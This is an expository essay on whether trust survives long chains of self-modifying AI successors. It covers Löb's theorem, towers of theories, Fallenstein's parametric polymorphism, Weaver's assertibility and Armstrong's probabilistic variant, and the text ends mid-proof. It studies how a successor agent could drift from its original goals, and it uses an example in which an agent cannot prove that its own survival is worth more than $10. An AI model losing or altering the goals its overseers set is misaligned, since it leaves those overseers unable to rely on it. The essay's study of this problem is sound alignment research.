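# Trust across long chains of self-modifying successors: do small errors compound?

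## What trusting a successor means, and why small doubts seem to multiply

A self-modifying agent is a system that pursues a goal and can change its own program. When it rewrites itself, or builds a second agent to carry on its goals, the new agent is its *successor*. The successor may then do the same. A *chain* is a sequence of agents in which each one produces or approves the next. Most of the literature is about software, but a family firm that passes from parent to child is also a chain.

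The first agent in a chain wants the later agents to keep some property, such as pursuing the original goal, reasoning correctly, or avoiding a certain kind of dangerous action. It can influence them only through the successor it builds now. Complete certainty at every link would give certainty about the whole chain, but near-certainty might not, because 99 per cent multiplied by itself enough times comes close to zero. Since 2013, researchers in logic, decision theory and statistics have looked for ways around this multiplication, and they have proved that a loss of this kind does occur in one setting.

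### Rewriting oneself as building a successor

For a program, there is little difference between improving itself and delegating to a successor. People usually keep the two apart, since someone who learns a new skill stays the same person, while someone who hires a manager risks the manager having other plans. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early work on the problem, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same. An agent is part of the world it acts on, and is made of the same sort of pieces as everything else in it. Its future self is therefore one more thing that its present choices will shape, with no special guarantee that it will share the agent's current goals. They compare the problem to royal succession, and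 to setting up an organisation that has to keep to its purpose over the years. They give two reasons why it is hard. The agent may be unable to specify exactly what it wants, and delegation is only worthwhile if the successor can learn and do things that the agent cannot.

The mathematician Nik Weaver reached the same identification through logic. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) distinguishes permission for a particular action, where an agent has to accept one finished judgement by somebody else, from general permission to act, where it has to accept judgements that nobody has made yet. General permission is harder to justify, and a machine that considers rewriting its own source code faces the same difficulty. Weaver also describes a way to reduce the difficulty by letting the second agent think but not act, which for a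 self-modifying machine could mean restricting the parts of its code that it may rewrite. But an agent that may only advise, or may only edit selected parts of itself, is a much less useful successor than one without these limits.

An agent that could check in advance everything its successor will do would already have done the successor's thinking. The *Vingean principle*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, requires that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting its every act. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a traveller who plans the drive to a new city but not each footstep on arrival, relying on a later self to work out the rest. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, describes the more ambitious goal of reasoning reliably about future versions of an agent that may be far more intelligent than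 the reasoner.

Without a list of the successor's actions, the agent has to rely on general properties of the successor's design. It can't predict that the successor will turn left at noon tomorrow, but it may be able to tell from the successor's program that the successor starts its motors only after finding a proof that the movement is safe. In a formal treatment, the successor's actions then appear only inside statements of the form "for every action, if the successor takes it, then the successor has proved it safe".

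The standard theory of rational choice offers little help with this because it treats agents as logically omniscient, meaning they know every consequence of what they know. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if such an agent knows its future self will act rationally, it also knows which policy that self will follow. The agent has nothing left to take on trust, so the theory assumes the problem away.

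A further requirement is *tiling*. A design tiles if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed the problem of finding such designs in 2013. Tiling matters because a safety feature that does not tile may last only one generation. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of the quantilizer, an agent that ranks the actions in some trusted range and picks at random from the best few, where an ordinary optimiser would take the single best one. The random choice protects against actions that look excellent only because of an error in the scoring. But a quantilizer has no special reason to build its successor as another quantilizer, so the successor may lack this protection.

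Tiling also makes it possible to reason about agents that nobody at the start of the chain could understand. Agent 999,999 designed the millionth agent, perhaps on principles that agent 1 could not follow, so agent 1 cannot check the design by inspecting it. It can still reason from how the millionth agent came about. Agent 2 has the property and approves only successors that have it, so agent 3 has it, and by the same reasoning so does agent 4. This is ordinary mathematical induction, and it applies to agent 1,000,000 as well as to agent 4, provided that every step is certain.

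### Löb's theorem

An agent could seek certainty about its successor through proof. Suppose the agent acts only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule in T. It can verify that the successor will act only on proofs in T. But to conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it also needs the premise that whatever T proves is true. This property is called *soundness*, and T cannot prove its own soundness.

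The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a consistent system that contains ordinary arithmetic, and any statement P. If the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it already proves P. In symbols, with □X for "X is provable":

□(□P → P) → □P

Suppose a system could prove, for every statement P, that P is true if the system proves it. If P is 0 = 1, Löb's theorem implies that the system proves 0 = 1 and is therefore inconsistent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system cannot trust itself about a statement unless it can already prove that statement.

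The proof of the theorem uses a sentence about its own provability. Let L be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". A standard construction in logic supplies such sentences. Suppose that T proves L. Then T also proves that L is provable, so it proves P. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that if L is provable, P is provable too. With the added premise that P is true if provable, T can derive "if L is provable, then P". This is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and hence P, whatever P is.

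A limited kind of self-trust is still possible. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is an infinite list, and *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite selection of these axioms. Every proof uses only finitely many axioms, so ZFC can prove that the axioms used in any given proof are consistent. But it cannot prove the single statement that every finite selection is consistent. An agent bound by the Vingean principle needs that single statement, because when the agent decides, the successor has not yet written its proofs.

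An agent that relies on proof seems able to trust only successors that reason in a weaker system than its own, and a sequence of ever weaker systems must eventually end. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*. Demski and Garrabrant describe the opposite failure, the procrastination paradox, in which agents that trust their future selves without any reason put off a task forever because they can always do it later.

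*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper about language models that might improve themselves repeatedly, lists this obstacle among the formal limits on such improvement. The paper replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a bounded horizon. That is a sensible trade, and most proposals since 2013 make some version of it. But without certainty at each step, an agent can't extend its trust to the millionth successor by simple induction, and has to ask how much trust remains after many approximate steps.

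### How the doubts multiply

Fix a chain and a property that the first agent wants to preserve. The *per-step error* at a given step, written ε, is the chance that the step fails to preserve the property, given that all earlier steps preserved it. The *survival probability* is the probability that every step so far has preserved it. Write S1 for the event that step 1 preserves the property, S2 for the same event at step 2, and so on. The chain rule of probability gives

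P(S1 and S2 and … and Sn) = P(S1) × P(S2 given S1) × … × P(Sn given S1, …, Sn−1)

and each factor on the right is 1 minus the per-step error at that step. So

survival probability = (1 − ε1) × (1 − ε2) × … × (1 − εn).

If the per-step error has the same value ε at all n steps, the product is (1 − ε)^n. This fall is *geometric decay*.

With ε at 1 per cent, the survival probability is 0.90 after ten steps, 0.37 after 100 and about one in 23,000 after 1,000. It halves roughly every 69 steps. For small ε the half-life is close to 0.69 divided by ε, so an agent with a tenth of the ε can go about ten times as many steps before its trust drops to the same level.

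| Per-step error | Half-life in steps | Survival after 1,000 steps | Survival after a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 | 0.999 | practically 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 693 million | 0.999999 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 69 billion | 0.99999999 | 0.99 |

The calculation in the last row can also be run backwards. Suppose an agent expects a billion modifications and will tolerate a total risk of 1 per cent. Then ε has to be about 10^-11 at every step, which is hard to establish by ordinary testing. To rule out an error rate above 10^-11 with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about 300 billion trials in a row without a failure, which takes nine and a half years at a thousand trials a second. The trials also have to resemble the situations in which the successor will later act,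 which is hard to arrange for a successor that is meant to do new things.

Whether a billion steps is realistic depends on what counts as a step. If each step is a whole new generation of a system, chains will be short for a long time. If every edit to a large program counts, a billion is less far-fetched. But the number of steps matters less than it seems to, because for small errors the probability of surviving n steps, each with error probability ε, is very nearly e^(−nε), which depends only on the product nε. Splitting one modification into ten pieces, each with a tenth of the risk, leaves the result the same. The argument that small errors compound has force when smaller steps do not bring proportionately smaller risks, for instance because each approval carries the same chance of a slip by the approver, however trivial the edit.

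Suppose someone's mind runs as a computer program, and she tries to become much cleverer through a billion small edits to herself, checking each with good but fallible human judgement. If she accepts every edit of which she is 99.9 per cent sure, and the remaining doubt is realistic, she will almost certainly end up with different values or without a working mind. If she insists on enough confidence in each edit to make a billion of them safely, she will find very few she can accept. Proof appealed to the early researchers because a correct proof from sound axioms adds no new doubt each time it is used.

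People arguably do something similar already. All learning changes the learner, and a human brain changes constantly over a lifetime, yet most adults keep recognisably the same values from one year to the next. The comparison has some force, although nobody has made a billion deliberate edits to how their own judgement works, and ordinary learning probably affects a person's values much less often than their knowledge. It suggests that the chance of going wrong need not be the same at every change, and that people who drift a little may drift back.

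The chain rule doesn't require the steps of a chain to be independent, because each ε is already conditional on earlier success. The reply that dependence between steps prevents us from multiplying is therefore a weaker one. Dependence changes the values of later errors, but not the rule for combining them. For example, suppose you draw cards without replacement from a pack of 100 that contains one marked card. If the marked card hasn't appeared yet, the chance of drawing it rises from 1 in 100 on the first draw to 1 in 51 on the fiftieth. Multiplying the chances of missing it gives 99/100 × 98/99 × … × 50/51 = 1/2, which is the correct chance of not drawing it in fifty draws. If you instead put each card back and reshuffle, the chance of drawing the marked card stays at 1 in 100, and the chance of missing it fifty times is 0.99^50, or about 0.61.

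### What the multiplication takes for granted

The product is a theorem of probability and holds for any agent design. But the conclusion that trust in a distant successor must vanish also needs three assumptions: that ε stays constant along the chain, that no later agent repairs an earlier failure, and that the first agent's trust requires every step so far to have succeeded. For any proposed design, we can ask whether each assumption holds.

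Even if the per-step error varies, the survival probability still goes to zero as long as the error never drops below some fixed ε > 0, because after n steps it is at most (1 − ε)^n. If the errors shrink quickly enough, the survival probability levels off above zero. Methods that give each successive change a smaller share of a fixed error budget rely on this.

Trusting each link to within 1 per cent usually means believing that its chance of failure is *at most* 1 per cent. With ε as that upper limit, (1 − ε)^n is a lower limit on the probability that a chain of n links survives, and does not show how likely failure is. If an auditor certifies each of a thousand links as at least 99 per cent safe, her certificates together guarantee almost nothing, yet it may be that no link carried any risk at all. The same formula describes a shrinking guarantee and a shrinking chance of survival, but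 they call for different responses from an agent deciding whether to build the chain, because better evidence about the links can restore a weak guarantee, while only better links can raise a low chance of survival.

Whether a failure is permanent depends on which property the chain is supposed to preserve. Omohundro (2008) observes that if a system alters the description of its own goals in the wrong way, its altered self will take actions that do not meet the original goals "for its entire future". He concludes that systems will modify themselves with great care. For goals, the permanence is hard to dispute, because an agent with the wrong goal sees the old goal as the mistake and has no motive to restore it. But an agent that still has the right goal has every reason to look for and fix a bug in its arithmetic or a poor rule for weighing evidence.

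When repair is possible, the survival probability is the wrong measure. It is the chance that no agent in the chain has ever lost the property, so a chain that failed at step 12 and recovered at step 13 still counts as a failure. The chance that the current agent has the property can be much higher. Any old institution would also score badly on survival, since all of them have had a bad leader or a bad decade at some point.

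The assumption people are most likely to overlook is what trust means. We might want a successor never to err, or we might want only *calibrated trust*, which means that when the agent learns that its successor assigns a statement probability p, the agent assigns it p as well, even though the successor may sometimes be wrong. Two examples show how much these standards can differ.

- Survival: each of a successor's next ten conclusions has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are. The chance that all ten are true is 0.8^10, about 0.11.
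- Calibrated trust: the successor assigns each conclusion a probability of 80 per cent, and its predecessor, on learning this, assigns each one 80 per cent too. The trust is complete, and about two of the ten conclusions will be false.

Most people already place calibrated trust in a good weather forecaster. They do not count a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain as a failure when the day turns out dry, and they do not multiply the forecaster's dry days together to decide whether to believe tomorrow's forecast. Agent 1 can also place calibrated trust directly in the thousandth agent by judging whether to adopt its probabilities, without relying on the verdicts of the 998 agents in between. But Agent 1 needs a reason for that trust. If its only reason is that each agent in between approved the next, and each approval was a little doubtful, the doubts multiply again.

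The compounding argument also depends on both kinds of trust, though the usual statement of it leaves this out. Suppose that agent 1 is 99 per cent sure of agent 2, and that agent 2 is 99 per cent sure of agent 3. Multiplying these figures gives agent 1's confidence in agent 3, about 98 per cent, only if agent 1 would adopt agent 2's estimate as its own, at least on the supposition that agent 2 is sound. This is because the chain rule applies to the beliefs of a single agent, and the two agents may have different evidence. Agent 1 therefore needs calibrated trust in agent 2 before it can calculate how its confidence in agent 3 decays. The true decay is faster than the formula gives if agent 2 is overconfident, and slower if agent 2 is too cautious.

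Calibrated trust also doesn't ensure that a successor wants what its predecessor wanted. A perfectly calibrated successor a hundred steps down the chain may estimate a 37 per cent chance that the original goal is still intact. Its predecessor should then believe that estimate and be alarmed by it. An agent that cares about both accurate beliefs and its original goal has to secure the goal by some other means, which brings back the questions of constancy and repair.

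Proof is the limiting case of calibrated trust. An agent would like to be justified, before seeing any proofs, in assigning probability 1 to every statement it learns its successor has proved. When both reason in the same formal system, Löb's theorem prevents this, and the first attempts to build trustworthy chains ran into this obstacle.

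## Successors approved by proof: certainty is kept and logical strength runs out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, was the first detailed attempt at such a chain. Their agent reasons in a formal system T and performs an act only after proving in T that the act is *acceptable*, meaning that it either achieves the agent's goal or leaves things harmlessly unchanged.

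The second half of the rule matters for successors. An agent usually can't predict whether its successor will ever find a useful act and prove it safe, so the agent can't prove that building the successor will achieve the goal. It might still be able to prove that anything the successor does will be acceptable. However, an agent that never does anything also satisfies the rule.

### Where the approval breaks down

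Suppose the agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule in the same system T. It could try to approve the successor like this:

1. The successor performs an act only if T proves that the act is acceptable.
2. If T proves that an act is acceptable, the act is acceptable.
3. So every act that the successor performs is acceptable.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's program. By Löb's theorem, T can prove step 2 only for acts that T already proves acceptable. The agent can therefore approve only a successor whose every possible act it has already checked itself, so the successor saves it no thinking.

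Nik Weaver illustrates how odd this is in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, with examples mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same system. The assistant reports that it has proved exactly the statement the machine needs before it may act. The machine knows that they share a system, yet it can't act on the report. It has to get the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed. The same thing can happen without an assistant. A machine may have a short proof that the statement it needs has a longer proof, but still be unable to act because the longer proof has more lines than it could ever write down.

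### The tower of theories

An agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T+1 be T together with the axioms that whatever T proves is true. An agent that reasons in T+1 can use these axioms to approve a successor that reasons in T, but not one that reasons in T+1. Let T+2 add the same kind of axioms about T+1, and so on. An agent in T+2 can approve a successor in T+1, which can approve one in T. The agent in T can't approve any successor that relies on proofs in this way, not even an exact copy of itself.

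An agent that starts at T+n therefore has at most n descendants. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff compare the level to a telomere, the cap on the end of a chromosome that shortens as a cell divides, until the cell can't divide any more.

Infinite levels don't remove the limit. Let T+ω contain the axioms of T+n for every whole number n. An agent in T+ω can vouch for T+5 or T+1,000,000, because T+ω includes the axioms needed for each. It can't vouch for T+ω itself, so it has to pick a whole number for its successor's level, and the levels count down from there. The levels continue past ω to T+ω+1, T+ω+2 and far beyond. Their labels are *ordinals*, which extend counting past the whole numbers. Any sequence of ordinals in which each is smaller than the last ends after finitely many steps. A chain that starts at ω+3 can pass through ω+2, ω+1 and ω, then drop to a trillion and count down. A higher starting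 level lets a later agent choose how long the chain will be, but the length is always finite.

"Weaker" is slightly loose here, because one system can prove another consistent without being stronger overall. A commenter pointed this out on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), the forum post that announced an early version of the draft. The logician Gerhard Gentzen, for example, proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic in a system that is neither stronger nor weaker than arithmetic. Two agents still can't take turns, each building the other's design. If A proves that B is sound, and B proves that A is consistent, then A can see that B has proved this and conclude that A is consistent. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

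The countdown seems to me a mild problem as a limit on the length of a chain. An agent that expects a billion rewrites can start at T plus a trillion and lose very little on the way down. The levels differ in what they can prove about the soundness of other levels, and most proofs that a particular act is safe would not use those results.

The loss of logical strength is more troubling as an account of how a reasonable agent thinks about itself. Replacing one sorting routine with a faster one uses up a level, just as a complete redesign does. If the agent's future self also counts as a successor, continuing to exist uses up levels too. Another commenter on the announcement asked for a concrete case in which the Löbian obstacle would cause trouble, and the reply described being offered $10 to kill yourself. An agent that can't conclude that its own future actions will be good can't prove that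 surviving is worth more than the $10.

One further comment suggested that an agent that reasons about all the consequences of its acts would foresee the shortening and plan around it. The agent might well foresee it, but as long as its rule demands a proof that the successor's acts are acceptable, foreseeing the shortening doesn't let it approve a successor of equal strength. For that it would need a different rule or a different kind of system.

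### Two ways to keep the chain going

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe proof-based chains that never end. One uses an infinitely descending sequence of systems, each with axioms that assert the soundness of the next. This seems to contradict what we just said about ordinals, so it helps to see how somebody could build such a sequence.

All possible proofs in the set theory ZFC can be listed in a fixed order. Let OK(n) be the statement that none of the first n proofs ends in a contradiction. A computer can check OK(n) for any given n, and the check always succeeds if ZFC is consistent. In a sequence of systems S0, S1, S2 and so on, each Sn consists of ordinary arithmetic plus the axioms "if OK(n), then whatever S(n+1) proves is true". An agent in S0 checks OK(0), concludes that S1 is sound, and approves a successor in S1. That successor checks OK(1) and approves one in S2. The index rises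 with each successor, so the chain never runs out of systems.

The drawback is that these systems prove something false. An agent in S0 that also believed ZFC to be consistent could vouch for an endless chain of systems, including ones that share all its assumptions about the chain, and so for its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules this out, and S0 instead proves that OK(n) fails for some n, meaning that ZFC contains a contradiction. Every agent in the chain therefore expects the approvals to stop at some enormous number that it can't name, which is false if ZFC is consistent.

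An agent with a false belief of this kind can still be useful. If ZFC is consistent, so are all the systems Sn, and a consistent system that contains arithmetic is always right when it proves that a checkable event will never happen. If the event did happen, the system could prove that it had, which would make the system inconsistent. But the system can be wrong when it proves that something will happen eventually, as it is about the contradiction in ZFC. A chain like this could be trusted to avoid a specified disaster, but could be trusted much less to finish a job.

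Benja Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* avoids the false belief. The name comes from programming, where polymorphic code works unchanged for many kinds of input. Here the proofs work unchanged for every value of an unspecified whole number k. The agent's goal must have the form "nothing goes wrong in the next k steps". Its system, U, contains the axioms of T and a slightly weakened rule for trusting its own proofs: if U proves a statement about k, and k is greater than zero, then the statement is true of k − 1.

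An agent in U can approve a successor that also reasons in U. The successor acts only when U proves that nothing will go wrong for the next k steps. By the rule, the agent may conclude that nothing will go wrong for the first k − 1 of those steps. The agent has also proved that the step in which it builds the successor is harmless, so together the two results cover k steps. Each link loses one step of foresight, but one step of time also passes, so the successor can use the same system, and so can its successor.

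U is also sound for every whole number k. When k is 0, the extra rule requires nothing, so it can't be false. If U is true for k = 0, then whatever U proves about k is true of 0, so the rule holds when k = 1. The same argument takes us from 1 to 2, and so on.

The agent can't prove that nothing will ever go wrong. We can see this from outside, because the proof works for every k. The agent can't combine the cases in this way because its system never proves that k is greater than zero, which would also prove the system's own consistency. The method suits goals such as "the reactor does not melt down in the next k steps". It doesn't suit "the parcel arrives eventually", because an agent that only needs to avoid mistakes for k steps can keep putting the delivery off. The idea later went through peer review. Replies to reviewers published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, point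 to a 2014 conference paper by Fallenstein and Nate Soares.

### Weaver's criticism

Weaver thinks part of the trouble comes from the rule for when a machine may act. A programmer can let it act on a proof that A is provable, not only on a proof of A. The machine can then use its assistant's report without checking every line, or act on a short proof that a longer proof exists. This doesn't require a stronger logical system. The programmer already trusts the system, or she wouldn't have chosen it, and she builds that trust into the rule.

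Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a system could have a property they called reflective coherence: whenever it proves that each instance of a general statement is provable, it also proves the general statement. Weaver shows that no consistent system of the usual kind has this property. The proof uses the general statement "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in this system". If a given number doesn't encode such a proof, the system can prove this by a finite computation. If the number does encode one, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the number doesn't encode one. This argument can be carried out within the system, so the system proves that every instance is provable. With reflective coherence, it would then prove the general statement, and so its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent system.

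So a machine can sometimes show that it could prove each instance, yet be unable to prove the general statement that would let it act. A programmer can't safely fix this by telling the machine to ignore the words "it is provable that" wherever they occur, because the machine would then accept false statements. For example, ordinary arithmetic proves that if it is provable that arithmetic is consistent, then it is provable that 0 = 1. Without the words "it is provable that", this becomes "if arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1".

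Weaver's own remedy is a new notion, *assertible*, meant to apply to a statement when there is a perfect rational justification for it. He adds it to a system of arithmetic with axioms that include *capture* (if A, then A is assertible) but not the reverse, *release* (if A is assertible, then A). He leaves out release because it would allow a contradiction similar to the liar paradox. Let L be the statement "L is not assertible". If L holds, capture makes L assertible, contradicting L, so L can't hold. Release then implies that L is not assertible, since L would hold if it were. But that is L itself, so L holds after all. Without release, the argument stops before it reaches a contradiction.

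The resulting system proves that all of its own theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. A programmer who lets a machine act on what is provably assertible gives it a usable form of trust in its own system. She supplies the step from assertible to true herself when she writes that permission.

For a long chain, the most interesting result is Weaver's theorem about repetition. If agents act on each other's findings of assertibility, each further link adds another "it is assertible that" in front of the conclusion. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible, or assertibly assertible, or so on to any finite depth. Adding links therefore doesn't weaken this guarantee, whereas each "probably" in "it's probably true that it's probably true" weakens the claim.

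### Two kinds of loss

In the plain tower of theories, each approval is certain if the axioms are true, but the level of the system falls with each successor. In the chain from the previous section, which has a constant error per step, confidence falls instead, while each agent can reason as strongly as the last.

| | Approval by proof, in the tower | Approval with a constant per-step error ε |
|---|---|---|
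| Confidence in each link | Complete, given the axioms | 1 − ε |
| What falls | Logical level, an ordinal | Survival probability |
| Loss per link | At least one level | The same fraction each time |
| How it ends | The last agent can't approve a successor | Approvals continue, and trust in the far end approaches zero |
| How to get a longer chain | Start at a higher level | Make ε smaller |

The last row shows the biggest practical difference. To allow a hundred times as many links, the designer of a proof-based agent adds two zeros to a number in the definition of its starting system, while the designer of a probabilistic agent has to make each step a hundred times safer and find evidence that it is. A proof-based chain that runs out of levels stops building successors, which may be a significant loss but is safe, whereas a probabilistic chain can go on building them long after one has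 lost the original goal.

The certainty in the left column depends on the axioms, though, and a sensible person has some doubt about axioms. Unlike a per-step error, this doubt does not compound from link to link. Suppose someone is 99.9 per cent sure that T plus a million is sound. That system contains all the systems below it, so if it is sound they all are, and she can be 99.9 per cent sure that the systems at all million links are sound. If each link instead added an independent 0.1 per cent of doubt, her confidence would be practically zero. A flaw in the formal definition of an acceptable act does not compound either. If the definition fails to capture what people care about, every link has that same flaw from the start.

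In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), an interview by Luke Muehlhauser, Fallenstein points out that a proof about a program tells us how it behaves on an ideal computer, while a cosmic ray can still hit a transistor in a real one. She would use proof for the ideal machine, then error correction and probability for the real one. Hardware errors can recur at every step, but engineers can make them very rare by adding a few redundant computers. If a computer gets a check wrong once in a million runs and failures are independent, the majority result of three such computers is wrong about three times in a trillion. With five computers, it is wrong about once in 10^17 runs, a risk of about one in a hundred million over a billion steps. A design flaw common to all five would invalidate this calculation.

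### Does a billion modifications require proof?

In the same interview, Fallenstein argues that an AI needs extremely high confidence at most of the steps if it is to keep its goals through billions of rewrites, and that formally verified proof is the only known way to get it. Large experiments aren't enough, because they would have to show how an early rewrite turns out after the AI has become far more capable and spread through the solar system. Nobody can simulate that without already having resources on that scale.

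Muehlhauser asked Fallenstein about an alternative from Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, who would try a *martingale* before mathematical logic. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value, like the fortune of a gambler who plays fair games. Such processes can keep the total chance of failure bounded over very long periods, even with some randomness at every step, because the failures are correlated rather than independent. Fallenstein agreed that this was more flexible than requiring a risk below one in 100 billion at each step. She still thought that most steps would need extreme confidence, and that a martingale doesn't provide a way to get it.

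The two of them took this up again in the comments on Muehlhauser's *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* (2013), which presented MIRI's research as an example of easy progress that others had neglected. Steinhardt objected to MIRI's focus on Löb's theorem because humans seem able to predict their own behaviour without running into it, and he hadn't seen an argument that AI should be different. Researchers also prove facts about programs all the time. No method can do this for every program, but a designer can stick to programs that are easy to analyse.

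Steinhardt thought MIRI had oversold Paul Christiano's work on probability and logic. Christiano agreed but defended the problem. He wrote that nobody yet had a formal framework for the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and that if humans do reason like that, there is something here to understand.

Fallenstein replied with the previous section's example of an emulated mind that edits itself a billion times. In her version, the mind was Steinhardt's, and he was trying to become superintelligent and save the world without losing his values. She could see no way for him to succeed without formally verified proofs for most of the changes.

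Steinhardt replied by considering an AI that has a routine for choosing its actions and is deciding whether to replace it with a new one. The AI wants to know that, from some point on, the new routine will always do better by the AI's own measure. This may be impossible to decide for an arbitrary routine, but the AI gets to pick the routine. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many regions and list every move between regions that might occur, including some that never will. The resulting finite diagram is straightforward to check. Failing that, he said, the AI could require a proof of safety for every proposed modification.

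Fallenstein pointed out that MIRI's work had started from this last suggestion. She also thought that Steinhardt relied on reasoning he denied to the AI. He believed the first AI would be safe because it would accept only modifications with safety proofs, and because what is proved safe is safe. The AI needs the same argument about its successor, but Löb's theorem is an obstacle to it. She said the difficulty was never that some safe programs lack proofs of safety. The detailed analysis Steinhardt had in mind works when you can follow the program line by line. Here the program writes another program, which writes another, and the last of them learns things that nobody at the start knew. You therefore have to be able to say that the program will reason correctly about the program it is creating.

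I think Fallenstein is right about this point of logic, and Steinhardt's finite diagrams don't answer it. They could handle a replacement sorting routine, because the new routine does the same job as the old one. But a diagram drawn by the predecessor won't cover a successor that is supposed to think of things the predecessor couldn't.

But she had also claimed that only proof would give enough confidence, which is harder to support. Steinhardt said that her arguments began to look "really fishy" when he thought about concrete cases, and that MIRI hadn't produced any. She answered that she could describe toy agents that run into the obstacle, but not a real self-rewriting AI, because nobody knew how to write one down. She suggested that he expected some form of reasoning to exist that was closer to human thought than to formal logic but still safe enough for self-modification, and he said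 this was essentially right, with some hedges. She could imagine it too but thought it unlikely, and neither had the evidence to settle the question.

Other commenters took up the comparison with humans. One observed that when people mispredict what they would do in some situation, the mistake affects only that situation, so being right on average is good enough. But a mistake about how changing one's own way of deciding will affect it carries into every later decision. Another mentioned a design that runs its proposed successors in simulation without proving anything about them. Fallenstein's point about the solar system applies to that design, at least for successors that will face conditions their builder can't reproduce.

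Her conclusion also doesn't apply equally to every part of the system. In the interview she accepts that an AI might use methods that merely tend to work, such as machine learning for processing images, because it can recover from mistakes there. But she doesn't think it could recover from a mistake in the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals. If only that code needs proof, and most rewrites leave it alone, the number of steps that require proof could be far below a billion.

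The proof-based agents were toy models from the start. In the discussion of the announcement, a defender of the draft said it was not meant to claim that the Gödelian difficulty would block AI, or that its formalism would suit a real one. MIRI added, in its replies to Open Philanthropy's reviewers, that the systems it has in mind need not resemble theorem-provers any more than humans do. Fallenstein expects any practical AI to be uncertain about many things and to reason with probabilities. She doubts that this removes the obstacle, since simple ways of reasoning about one's own probabilities run into similar self-referential arguments. A commenter on the announcement likewise argued that probability weakens the impossibility proofs but does not prove that self-trust is possible.

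## Armstrong's probabilistic version of Löb's theorem: the errors that remove the obstacle also add up

In April 2013, Stuart Armstrong tested whether probability could get around the obstacle. He asked whether Löb's theorem still holds for a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. He found that the theorem fails if the system allows a small error whenever it reasons about its own probabilities. The error can be arbitrarily small, but not zero. In a chain, agent 1 has to reason about agent 2's reasoning about agent 3, and so on, so the small errors have many chances to add up.

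### Löb's argument with an error term

In the original theorem, □Q means "Q is provable". Armstrong adds an error term to the box, written here in angle brackets, so that □⟨a⟩Q means the system gives Q a probability of at least 1 − a. For example, □⟨0.05⟩Q means a probability of at least 95 per cent. He treats □⟨0⟩Q as the original □Q.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on three facts about provability, and Armstrong replaces each with a probabilistic counterpart. The sign ⊢ means "the system can prove", and the letters in the brackets stand for errors that can be arbitrarily close to zero.

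1. If ⊢ A, then ⊢ □⟨a⟩A.
2. ⊢ □⟨a⟩A → □⟨c⟩□⟨a+b⟩A.
3. ⊢ □⟨a⟩(A → B) → (□⟨b⟩A → □⟨a+b⟩B).

The first principle is that if the system can prove a statement, it can also prove that the statement's probability is above any level you choose short of certainty. The second is that if the system gives A a probability of at least 90 per cent, it is almost sure that it gives A at least 89.9 per cent. The same holds for 89.99 or 89.999, but not for 90. The third is that when the system draws a conclusion from two premises, its doubt about the conclusion can be as large as the sum of its doubts about the premises.

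A probabilistic Löb's theorem would run as follows: for every a below 1, if the system can prove □⟨a⟩Q → Q, then it can prove Q. To see whether the usual proof still works, fix such an a and Q, and choose some b smaller than a. Let L be a sentence that the system proves equivalent to □⟨b⟩L → Q, which means "if L has probability at least 1 − b, then Q". The system can then prove each of these lines:

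- A: □⟨c⟩(L → (□⟨b⟩L → Q)), by principle 1 and the definition of L.
- B: □⟨d⟩L → □⟨d+c⟩(□⟨b⟩L → Q), by principle 3 and line A.
- C: □⟨d⟩L → (□⟨e⟩□⟨b⟩L → □⟨d+c+e⟩Q), by principle 3 and line B.
- D: □⟨d⟩L → □⟨e⟩□⟨d+f⟩L, by principle 2.
- E: □⟨d⟩L → □⟨d+c+e⟩Q, by lines C and D, with d + f set equal to b.
- F: □⟨d⟩L → Q, by line E and the assumption about Q, with d + c + e set equal to a.

The proof now needs line F to be the sentence L, but F differs from L only in having the error term d instead of b. If d and b were equal, the system would have proved L. It could then prove □⟨b⟩L by principle 1, and L and □⟨b⟩L together would give Q.

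But d + f = b, and f, the extra error from principle 2, is never zero. Suppose a is 10 per cent, b is 5 per cent and f is 0.1 per cent. Then L amounts to "if L is at least 95 per cent probable, then Q", while line F amounts to "if L is at least 95.1 per cent probable, then Q". If L had a probability of 95.05 per cent, it would meet the condition in L but not the one in line F. A smaller f narrows this gap but never closes it, so the proof stops at line F.

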